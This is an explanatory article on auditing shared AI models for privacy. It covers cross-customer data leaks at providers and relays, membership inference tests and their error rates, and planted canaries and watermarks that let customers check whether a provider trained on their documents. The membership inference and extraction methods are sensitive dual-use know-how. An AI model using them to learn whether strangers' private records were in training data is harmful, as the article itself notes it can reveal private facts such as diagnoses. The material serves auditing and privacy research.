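# Auditing shared AI models without exposing other customers' data or customizations

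## What customers of a shared model have in common, and what an audit must find out

Most organizations that use a large language model get access through a provider, which runs the same model for many other customers. A customer here is an organization or person with its own account on a service that others also use (security engineers usually write "tenant"). A shared model is one set of weights that serves many customers. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Some organizations go further and create a jointly trained model, which they train together on records that they do not show each other.

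Sharing a model keeps the price down, but customers need to know whether others can learn about their data or customizations, such as the instructions they have written for the model or the extra training they have paid for. They also need to know whether the model is safe for their intended use. An audit tries to answer both questions with evidence beyond the provider's word.

### One request and the layers it passes through

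A law firm might use contract-review software that runs on a hosted model. When a lawyer uploads a contract, the software sends the model a single block of text containing a page of fixed instructions followed by the contract.

The text may go first to a relay, a service that passes many customers' requests on to model providers, often under a single account of its own. One subscription gives access to models from several companies, but everything passes through the relay's computers and some of it may stay there. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the security site Cybernews found 17.6 million files that 302.ai, a relay, had left in open storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. Nobody has confirmed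 malicious access. A customer could have audited the model provider thoroughly without learning about these files.

At the provider, a request passes through ordinary web infrastructure before it reaches a model. *AI API security* (2026), a blog post by the browser-security vendor cside, lists the parts that spread traffic over many machines and choose a route for each request, the queues where requests wait, the caches that keep recent data in memory, and the connection pools. A connection pool is a set of open lines to a database that a server lends to one request after another, because opening a new line each time is slow. All customers use these same parts at the same time. Each part briefly holds one customer's material and then moves on to the next customer's, so a mistake at the changeover can give one customer another's data.

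The provider may also check its prompt cache, a store of intermediate results that lets it skip work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Caching suits the firm's standing instructions because they are repeated at the start of its prompts. On Anthropic's Claude models, text read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, according to *Bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, a report from LiteLLM, which makes relay software.

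Then the request reaches the weights, which sit in the memory of specialized chips that many customers use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes serving Claude to millions of users through the company's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Two customers of the same model may therefore share little besides its weights. If the law firm has customized the model, the service can add an adapter to the shared weights at this point. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one customer or task.

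Training data is the remaining shared layer, and the least visible one, because it shaped the model before any customer sent a request. Whether a customer's own requests are used in later training depends on the kind of account. According to the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic keeps a consumer's data for five years if the consumer allows its use for improving models, and for 30 days otherwise. The standard period for commercial accounts is 30 days. Enterprises can arrange for zero retention, but Anthropic's staff must switch it on separately for each organization, so the arrangement may not carry over to a new subsidiary's account.

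### Cases in which content reached the wrong customer

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to talk to a cache of user information. The library reused a pool of connections, each of which worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a request was canceled after it entered the queue, its response could stay behind, and the next, unrelated request on that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error message, but if the leftover data happened to be of the type the new request expected, the server treated it as valid. On March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations, which gave every connection a small chance of returning bad data.

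The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history. The bug may also have shown other subscribers the payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. These details included name, email and payment address, card type, expiration date and the last four digits of the card. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI believed that very few people's data actually reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

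In 2025 a similar mix-up affected the output of models themselves. On September 23 Google discovered that Vertex AI, its service for using hosted models, had been sending some responses to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) trace this to internal proxies, the servers that pass traffic along, some of which mishandled requests with an "Expect: 100-continue" header. A client uses this header to ask for a go-ahead before sending the body of its request. The connection fell out of step, and the response to one request was sent as the response to a later one.

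Google said the fault affected "a limited amount of responses" but did not give the number of customers affected or the date it began. It occurred only with streaming requests, where the answer arrives piece by piece, and only with certain models from outside Google, including Claude, Mistral's models, DeepSeek and Llama. Google fixed the fault for Claude by September 26 and for everything else by September 28, and published the notice on October 21. Customers who had deployed their own model on a dedicated or private endpoint (the address to which requests go) were unaffected, while some who used a public endpoint were exposed. This suggests the fault was in the shared system that receives requests, not in the models. *CVE-2025-11915 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), classes the fault as one in an exclusively hosted service, so customers had nothing to patch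 and nothing they could inspect.

The tools that feed data to a model can also expose one customer's data to another. On June 4, 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in the server that connects its data to AI assistants. The bug could have shown one organization's tasks, comments and files to users in another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reported Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard (2025) noted that no external attack caused the incident.

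In all these cases the provider confirmed the fault, and it could read its own logs to do so. Customers can see only their own screens, which makes a fault much harder for them to confirm. On June 5, 2026, users reported that Claude had answered prompts they had never written, and in one widely shared case one user's task appeared in a stranger's response. Anthropic logged about three hours of "elevated errors" on five models that day. cside judged the reports consistent with a leak between customers but noted that Anthropic had not confirmed one.

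A dispute that summer on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, shows how hard it is to settle such a suspicion. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, the developer canardleteer described working on a Rust project on a Linux machine when the AI agent began looking for files in a named person's folder on a Mac, then wrote a design document in Chinese for an unrelated web project. Cursor's staff replied that the model had made the material up and that no data had crossed between accounts. The developer answered, "How do you really know?", and went through the record of the agent's actions. The Mac folders did not exist on the Linux machine, and every attempt to read them had failed, so the agent had not opened another person's files. But the record did not show whether the names came from another customer's session, from training data or from the model's own invention. Models do invent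 detailed and coherent material, and a model that receives an empty input by mistake can still write a fluent reply. One odd output is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Staff had also suggested turning off the privacy setting before trying to reproduce the problem, which would have meant disclosing more data to investigate a possible leak.

### What training leaves in the weights

Misdelivery is a fault in the systems around the model. Because of how training works, data can also pass between customers through the model's weights without any fault.

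A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase has probability 0.09. Engineers usually work with the loss, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, which for this phrase is about 0.80. A low loss means the text was close to what the model predicted.

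Training begins with random weights. A program runs a piece of text through the model, computes the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as a few thousand of the law firm's past contract reviews. Both procedures adjust the weights to make the text in the dataset more probable. A record in the dataset therefore tends to have a somewhat lower loss than if it had been left out, and a model may come to reproduce word for word an unusual passage that occurs many times.

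The loss on its own proves little, because a standard confidentiality clause is easy to predict whether or not any particular firm's contract was in the training data. The tester needs a statistical test of whether the loss is lower than expected for a similar text that the model was not trained on. They assume that nothing happened (here, that the record was not in the training data), estimate which scores would be usual if that were true, and answer "yes" only when the actual score is unusual enough. The false positive rate is how often the tester answers "yes" when the true answer is no.

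Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of its positive answers can be wrong if few of the records checked were in the training data. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 letters, 100 of which were in the training data, with a test that detects 60 of those 100 and has a false positive rate of 5%. The test will also flag 495 of the other 9,900 letters, so only about one in nine of its 555 positive answers will be right. A stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms, and even if it detected only 20 of the 100 real cases, two thirds of its positive answers would be correct. Anyone claiming that a particular letter was in the training data needs the stricter threshold.

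### Why a customer cannot simply look

Suppose the law firm suspects that the model has memorized other firms' contracts, and tries to extract one. The firm learns little from a failed attempt, because a better one might have worked. A successful attempt would itself leak another firm's contract, without that firm ever having agreed to take part in the test.

Assessing safety runs into the same obstacle. A customer can and should test the model with its own prompts, but some of the best evidence of how a model behaves in use is in the provider's logs, which are full of other customers' conversations. The best explanation of its faults may be in training data that belongs to someone else. Examining the weights alone isn't enough to establish safety either. Anthropic's postmortem described three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September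 2025, so a safety result applies to the service as it ran at the time of the test.

Handing the material over under a confidentiality agreement does not solve this. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide by OpenMined, which makes a software tool for remote audits, argues that an owner can hardly enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. Published work offers three ways around the problem.

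One way to audit a shared model without exposing other customers' data is to test only with one's own data and accounts. A customer can open two accounts and check whether anything it does in one shows up in the other. It can also plant a canary, a made-up record, in its own training data and test the finished model for traces of it. Any data that leaks in these tests belongs to the tester. The results are direct evidence about the customer's own material, but any conclusion about other customers' material has to be inferred.

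Another approach is to run the test where nobody can read the inputs, and to release only the result. An older version relies on people and locked rooms. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, researchers with a special sworn status enter without electronic devices, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without the results, which an employee sends on after a review. OpenMined proposes doing the same remotely. The auditor writes code against fake copies of the data, the owner approves or refuses it, and only the approved answer leaves the server. Where several owners do not trust one another, the computation can run in an enclave, a hardware-protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. Privacy still depends on which questions the owners approve, because a sufficiently detailed answer reveals the records behind it.

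The remaining option is to rely on an independent party who may inspect the material and report back without passing it on. This requires the least technical skill from the customer but the most trust. OpenMined, which has its own product to promote, doubts that such parties are easy to find. An intermediary between a hospital and a bank would have to understand both health care and banking, and organizations that do are usually in one of those businesses and have their own interests in the data. Each additional data owner makes the search harder.

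## Membership inference and how well it works

A customer who suspects that a provider trained on its documents can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. The tester does not need to see the training data, so someone outside the provider can attempt it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an outsider could tell whether a particular genome had contributed to published statistics. Shokri and colleagues later showed that membership inference also worked on neural networks that sort inputs into categories.

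### From a loss to a decision

The tester computes a score for a record from the model's output and answers "yes" if the score would be unusual for a model trained without that record.

The usual score is the loss, which is low when the model predicted the text well. Some testers use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A phrase with a loss of 0.80 has a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Both scores require the model's token probabilities, so a customer whose service returns only finished text cannot compute them.

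The comparison is hard because a text can be easy to predict without having been in the training data, and a page of part numbers may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Some corrections need little computation and use only the model under test. One divides the perplexity by a measure of how far zlib, a common compression program, can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a text from outside the training data contains more very improbable tokens.

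The expensive correction uses reference models, which the tester trains on similar data to learn how the record scores when it is in the training set and when it is not. The best-known test of this kind is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The tester trains many reference models, about half of them on data that includes the record x, and fits one bell curve to the losses from the models trained with x and another to the losses from the models trained without it. The score is the likelihood ratio

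Λ(x) = p_in(f(x)) / p_out(f(x))

where f(x) is the loss of x in the model under test, and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at that loss. Suppose the reference models trained with x have an average loss of 2.2 on it and the others an average of 2.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the model under test has a loss of 2.1. The ratio is then about 6, which means that a loss this low is six times as likely if x was in the training data.

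A ratio of 6 means the odds that x was in the training data are six times what they were before the test, not that they are 6 to 1. If only one in 100 of the records the tester might have checked was used in training, the probability rises from 1% to about 6%. The tester has to choose how large the ratio must be before answering "yes".

### Why the false positive rate matters most

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of training records the test catches) against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a test that ranks every training record above every record from outside the training data has an AUC of 1.

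The AUC averages over every threshold, including those with too many false positives to act on. A test that wrongly flags a third of the records that weren't used in training is useless to a customer who wants to confront a provider. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%, is more useful. It is the share of training records the test identifies when it wrongly flags only that percentage of other records.

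As in the example of the insurer's letters, false alarms can outnumber correct answers when the provider used few of the records checked. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a test that catches 10% of the training records gives 10 correct flags and 99 false ones on 10,000 records of which the provider used 100, so only 9% of its positive answers are right. In general, the share of positive answers that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

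precision = (s × TPR) / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

where s is the share of the checked records that were in the training data, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If the provider had used 5,000 of the 10,000 records, the same test would produce 500 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 91%. A customer usually doesn't know s, so it cannot say how much a single positive answer is worth.

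### Why weak tests misled, and what a strong one found

For several years, some papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for membership inference on language models, while others found that the same kinds of test barely beat guessing.

The high figures came largely from how researchers chose their records. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training records and articles from after 2023 as the non-training records. Articles from the two periods differ in wording and subject, so a program can separate them without consulting a model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues did this with a classifier that only counted words. It caught 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best test previously proposed on that benchmark.

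Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. That order is random, so the text before and after any point in training is of the same kind, but a model saved at that point has trained only on the earlier text. Six published tests, run on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (another name for weights), had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

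None of those six tests calibrates its score with reference models, so the result doesn't show whether the tests were too weak or the models retained too little of their training data to detect. Training reference models for a large language model takes so much compute that nobody had tried it at scale until Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Their models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They were trained on text from C4, a large public collection of web pages. For each experiment, the researchers trained each reference model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million examples, so that some models had seen a given example and others hadn't. They then ran LiRA with 128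 reference models. Doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Under normal training conditions, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens of text per parameter, LiRA clearly beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

| Parameters in the model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
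| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The researchers had expected model size to make little difference because they increased the training data in proportion to it, and they could only suggest explanations for the uneven pattern. When they fixed the dataset at about 8.3 million examples, larger models leaked steadily more.

Repeated training on the same data had a clearer effect. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half the data. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Customers' fine-tuning datasets are small, and training often makes several passes over them, so the figures for ordinary pretraining may understate the risk for private adapters.

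An attack with a reasonable AUC can still give unreliable answers about individual records. The conference version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that randomness in training made many membership decisions statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. A positive answer is also weak evidence that the model would reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest LiRA scores in the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training examples. The easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

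Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. Customers of a commercial model cannot train 128 copies of it, so they should expect worse results.

### Results on newer open models

Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a model family built with more modern methods. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data as well as the weights. Llama and Qwen, two popular families with downloadable weights, do not come with their training data, so nobody can check whether a test's answers about them are correct.

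Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to an ideal experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, using the same data in the same order as the institute had. The only planned difference was that they inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were similar in length, source and difficulty. The institute's own model, trained without any of these documents, served as a closer reference than any outside tester would have.

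The main results come from 4,832 pairs of real documents that had not appeared earlier in training, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so a single appearance has a measurable effect. The AUC was 0.767. The test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. At the 1% rate, fewer than one in 100 positive results would be correct if 0.2% of the documents checked had been inserted, compared with 17% if 5% had been inserted and 79% if half had.

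Some types of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the detection rate at 1% false positives rose to 52% for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but was only 5.5% for scientific papers. Repetition made an even bigger difference. The test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight, although the later figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. A template that a firm reuses in hundreds of contracts is therefore easier to detect than a letter it wrote once.

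An archive is easier to test than a single document because small effects add up across documents. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect an inserted collection 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. A tester would need 87 pairs with a weaker reference, the institute's published model from just before this stage of training.

These numbers hold only if the comparison documents are of the same kind as the suspect ones, which is easy to get wrong. Scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers, and their gain was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified them as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A law firm that compared its contracts with news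 articles could make the same mistake, and testing more contracts would not correct it.

Most of the test's power came from the reference model. On the same matched documents, scores that used only the model under test had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 published tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and got somewhat better results. They matched training and non-training records for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, but not for how difficult they were for the model. The best average AUC was 0.68, which was reached by both the zlib correction, one of the oldest and simplest methods, and a test that learns from labeled examples.

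The kind of data mattered more than the size of the model. Among the tests that worked at all, the average AUC was 0.86 on purpose-written math problems and 0.59 on everything else. Forum posts about mathematics were hardly easier to detect than other text, so mathematical content does not explain the difference. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the AUC for one set of grade-school problems was between 0.95 and 1.00. In the main tests, the average AUC rose only from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.61 at 32 billion. A particular customer's records may therefore be much easier or harder to detect than a model's overall AUC suggests.

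### Testing one model without reference models

An auditor of a deployed service normally has one finished model and no budget to train reference models, which are used to estimate how a record would score if the model had never trained on it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) proposes estimating this from the model under test instead. The method scores records that resemble the one being tested but were not in the training data, fits a bell curve to those scores, and measures how unusual the tested record's score would be under that curve.

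If the neighbors are too different from the record, their scores are of little use for judging it. If they are too similar and the model has memorized the record, they score well too, which shrinks the difference the tester is looking for. The researchers either picked similar images from a held-out set or generated variations with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the strongest version, they scored the neighbors on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it had memorized much.

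On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures, the strongest version of the neighbor test identified 85.0% of the training images it was tested on, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA, which uses reference models, identified 97.0%, and an earlier single-model method by Steinke and colleagues identified 23.4%. Defenses widened the relative gap between the neighbor test and LiRA. Against a training method designed to reduce such leaks, the neighbor test identified 21.5% and LiRA 69.2%. With differentially private training, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record, the neighbor test identified 2.5% and LiRA 12.2%.

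The rates are high partly because the researchers gave all 500 test images wrong labels to make the models memorize them, so the results reflect the worst case more than ordinary records. A provider's internal auditors can easily keep the early copy of the model, but a customer would rarely get it. Rita and colleagues leave language models to future work. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, an older test that compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself averaged an AUC of 0.59, which gives little reason to expect the image results to carry over to text.

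### The same test as an audit and as an intrusion

The calculation is the same whoever owns the record, but what the tester learns depends on the owner. When a law firm tests its own contract, it already knows what the contract says, and a positive result is evidence about the provider's conduct. When the firm tests a competitor's contract that it has obtained, a positive result suggests that the competitor's document reached the provider, a fact the competitor may have wanted to keep private.

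The fact that someone's record was used to train a model can itself be private information. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. The tester would already need a copy of the record or something close to it, but an employer or insurer might well have one. Because of this risk, *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, recommends membership inference tests for authorized audits.

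Testing a model with made-up records does not expose anyone's data, because the records describe no real person. Made-up records also avoid a weakness of real ones. A test with real records cannot prove that the model was trained on them, because the tester does not know how the same model would have scored them if it had been trained without them.

Membership inference works poorly on pretraining data, which limits intruders as much as auditors. Someone testing whether a model was trained on a stranger's document would usually learn nothing if the document appeared only once among billions. Documents with many copies, and small datasets that a model trained on repeatedly, are less protected.

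### What a low score shows

A low membership score means that the test found no sign of the record. How strongly this suggests that the record wasn't used in training depends on how often the test detects records that were. With the 3.8% detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, the test would miss about 96 of every 100 training documents. A customer who put the chance that a record was used at 50% before the test should still put it at 49% after a negative result. A negative result from a well-matched collection test that detects use 80% of the time, with 5% false positives, should lower a 50% chance to about 17%.

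Even a correct negative result applies only to the exact text tested. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased or lightly edited text may keep the sensitive information while no longer matching the original. A provider might have removed names from a contract and reworded passages before training on it, in which case the original contract could score low. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high score cannot prove a copyright or licensing claim about one document, because it does not distinguish that document from similar texts in the training data.

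A membership score also depends only on the model's weights, so it doesn't show where else a provider or relay keeps the data. For example, the chat logs that 302.ai left in open storage could have leaked without changing any model's score.

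## Testing with planted records of one's own

A study of privacy policies reported by Stanford (2025) found that six leading US AI companies train their models on users' inputs, and that only some of them let consumers opt out. Large providers state publicly that they do not train on business customers' documents by default. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) point out in *Behavioral Canaries* that customers have no technical means of checking this.

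Membership inference is a way to test whether a model was trained on a customer's record, using only that record and the model's output. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it cannot prove this for a commercial model. They also describe tests that can, most of which require the customer to prepare its data before the provider receives it.

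### The model that nobody outside can train

A customer who accuses a provider has to show that the model's score on its record would be unusual if the provider had left the record out. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the provider collects a record x and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false positive rate is the chance that the test answers "yes" when the provider removed x:

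FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], over models f trained without x

T(f, x) is the score of x in the model f, and S is the set of scores that count as a "yes". The probability is over all the models that training without x might have produced. Researchers with a small dataset can train many such models and count the false alarms. A customer of a commercial model does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could not pay for another training run even if it did.

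Published tests use substitutes for the missing models, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them. The most common substitute is text written after the provider stopped collecting data. The tester runs the test on these texts and takes the share of "yes" answers as the false positive rate. But the false positive rate for a text x is the share of models trained without x for which the test would answer "yes", and testing one model on other texts doesn't measure that. Suppose half of all models trained without x gave it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always had a loss of 1. A test that answers "yes" when the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong about x for half of these models, but it would never answer "yes" on the later texts, so the tester would report a false positive rate of zero. Later texts also differ from earlier ones in subject and style, which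 is what made the WikiMIA benchmark misleading.

Other researchers try to remove that difference with a "debiased" comparison set. One team compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. This method works only for records from a narrow window. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material. Even if the date is correct, the provider may have collected that source a year earlier, and then none of the tested papers would be in the training data. Recent texts have also had little time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorized them.

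The last substitute is the unpublished draft, which an author can compare with the published version to test whether a developer trained on it. A model can assign the published version much higher probability without having been trained on it, because a finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality and completeness, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia discusses the books. To measure the error rate properly, someone would have to replace the name everywhere on the web and train the model again. The problem is smaller for a private contract, since few people quote it, but its final version still differs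 from its drafts.

### A record drawn at random

All of these substitutes are attempts to reconstruct afterward what else the record might have been. Zhang and colleagues propose defining the alternatives beforehand. The customer lists a set X of possible canaries, draws one uniformly at random, and plants it in its data. Once the model is finished, the customer computes the loss of every candidate in X and ranks them from lowest to highest. It rejects chance as an explanation if the planted canary is among the first k, for a k chosen in advance.

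The false positive rate of this test is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of candidates. When the candidates are ranked by their loss under a finished model whose provider did not use the canary, at most k of them can occupy the first k places. The customer drew the canary uniformly at random from X, and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that the canary is one of those k candidates is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for each such model separately, so it also holds on average over every model that training might have produced, and nobody needs to train another one. It holds even if a model behaves oddly on one particular string, because the customer was unlikely to draw that string.

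In the paper's example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers. If the real one is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss, the false positive rate is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Scoring a billion numbers would take a long time, so a tester can estimate the rank, with less certainty, from a random sample of alternatives. With 999 alternatives, the best possible result is first place out of 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

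The guarantee requires a random draw, which a customer who wants to convince a court should be able to document. The planted string must also carry no information, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest random-looking text in a part of a web page that only automated crawlers read. A law firm could put such a string in the documents it sends to a model. The test would expose nothing belonging to other customers, because the alternatives are strings that the firm made up.

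The ranking comes from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, who used it to measure how much a model memorizes. They expressed the rank as "exposure":

exposure = log₂(n) − log₂(rank)

where n is the number of alternatives. First place among about a million alternatives gives an exposure of 20. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains how to read the number when a tester has planted many canaries. Without any memorization the average exposure is about 1.44, not zero, so a small positive value means nothing. Jagielski prefers the median, which is about 1 under pure chance. A median exposure of 10 means that half the canaries have a lower loss than all but about one in 1,000 of the alternatives, so a test with its threshold there would catch half of them at a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

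### How many copies a canary needs

A test with a low false positive rate can still miss planted records, because the model may not have memorized the canary. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) measured how detection depends on the number of marked documents. They appended one random string to many documents, trained small language models on them, and compared the loss on that string with the losses on other random strings. Marking more documents made the string easier to detect, but going beyond about 200 helped only slightly. Longer strings worked better because the losses on unplanted strings varied less. Adding training data weakened the signal, but using a larger model restored it.

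To check a large model without training one, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already in its data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of 341 billion tokens. Some of that text contains hashes, fixed-length codes that software computes from files and that look random. Wei and colleagues could detect these reliably once they occurred more than about 90 times. Longer hashes needed far fewer occurrences. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12, while the 32-character ones needed more than 100.

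Copies of a planted string have to be in different documents. Two of the long hashes occurred often but left only a weak trace, and Wei and colleagues found that each was repeated many times within the same document. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that repeating a short or medium-length made-up sequence 100 times in a document did not help to show that a model had trained on that document. A firm that wants to test its provider would therefore do better to put one long string in several hundred contracts than to repeat it inside one. Several customers of a shared model can also use random strings at once, since strings planted by different owners hardly affected each other in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The other kind of mark they tested, which swaps letters for identical-looking characters from other alphabets, became weaker as more owners used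 it.

### Marks that show up in the model's writing

The ranking test requires the model's loss on a text that the customer supplies. If a service returns only finished text, the customer needs a mark that changes what the model writes. Watermarks, the second route that Zhang and colleagues accept, can do this. The customer uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model rephrase the customer's documents with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on these documents picks up a trace of the preference, which can be detectable even if only 5% of the training text is marked. The random key serves the same purpose as the random canary, since a model that was not trained on the documents should favor the green words only by chance.

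Rephrasing every sentence is a drastic change to a contract. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make smaller edits. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and have a language model adjust individual sentences so that the two words of a pair appear in the same record more often. To test a model, they ask it for 20,000 pieces of text and count how many of the secret pairs occur together unusually often. If the model did not learn from the marked data, the secret pairs should occur together no more often than any other 250 pairs, which lets them calculate the false positive rate for any model or training method.

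They marked three sets of exam-style questions and fine-tuned four open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on them. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 and 10 for two earlier methods that also need only generated text. It still worked when the marked questions made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning text. But each model was fine-tuned for three passes over its data, and the test prompt asked for the same kind of text as the marked records. These conditions are closer to a customer's private fine-tuning job than to training a provider's next general model on trillions of tokens that include a few hundred marked contracts.

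### Long passages as evidence

The third route needs no preparation. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage of the customer's own text, chance is a poor explanation. Newspapers and other plaintiffs have used such output in lawsuits against AI developers. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound:

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

where P is the set of prompts the customer tries and U is the set of plausible continuations. If the customer tries 1,000 prompts and a million continuations were equally plausible, the false positive rate is about one in 1,000. The bound explains why a model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has shown nothing, and why a prompt that contains the answer is worthless. For the law firm, a standard confidentiality clause would be weak evidence, while three sentences about the facts of one deal would be strong.

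Nobody can count U exactly, and real continuations are not equally likely, so the formula is more useful for choosing passages than for calculating precise error rates. The larger drawback is that models rarely reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data, as the extraction estimates by Hayes and colleagues suggest.

### Replies to the argument

Later work has mostly accepted the argument about single records and looked for a weaker claim that a tester can still prove. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) controls the share of wrong entries in a list of suspected records. A plaintiff with thousands of documents may care more about that share than about any one document. As with the insurer's letters, a test with a low false positive rate can still produce a list that is mostly wrong.

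The method of Liu and colleagues compares each record with records the developer is known not to have used, turns the comparison into a probability, and applies a standard correction for testing many records at once. The target was 5% wrong entries. For one model, the method's lists contained 4.94%, and an earlier method's contained 13.11%. The guarantee assumes that the known unseen records resemble the unseen records among those being tested. Liu and colleagues met this condition by randomly splitting the unseen half of a benchmark. A customer would have to find such records itself, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues started from.

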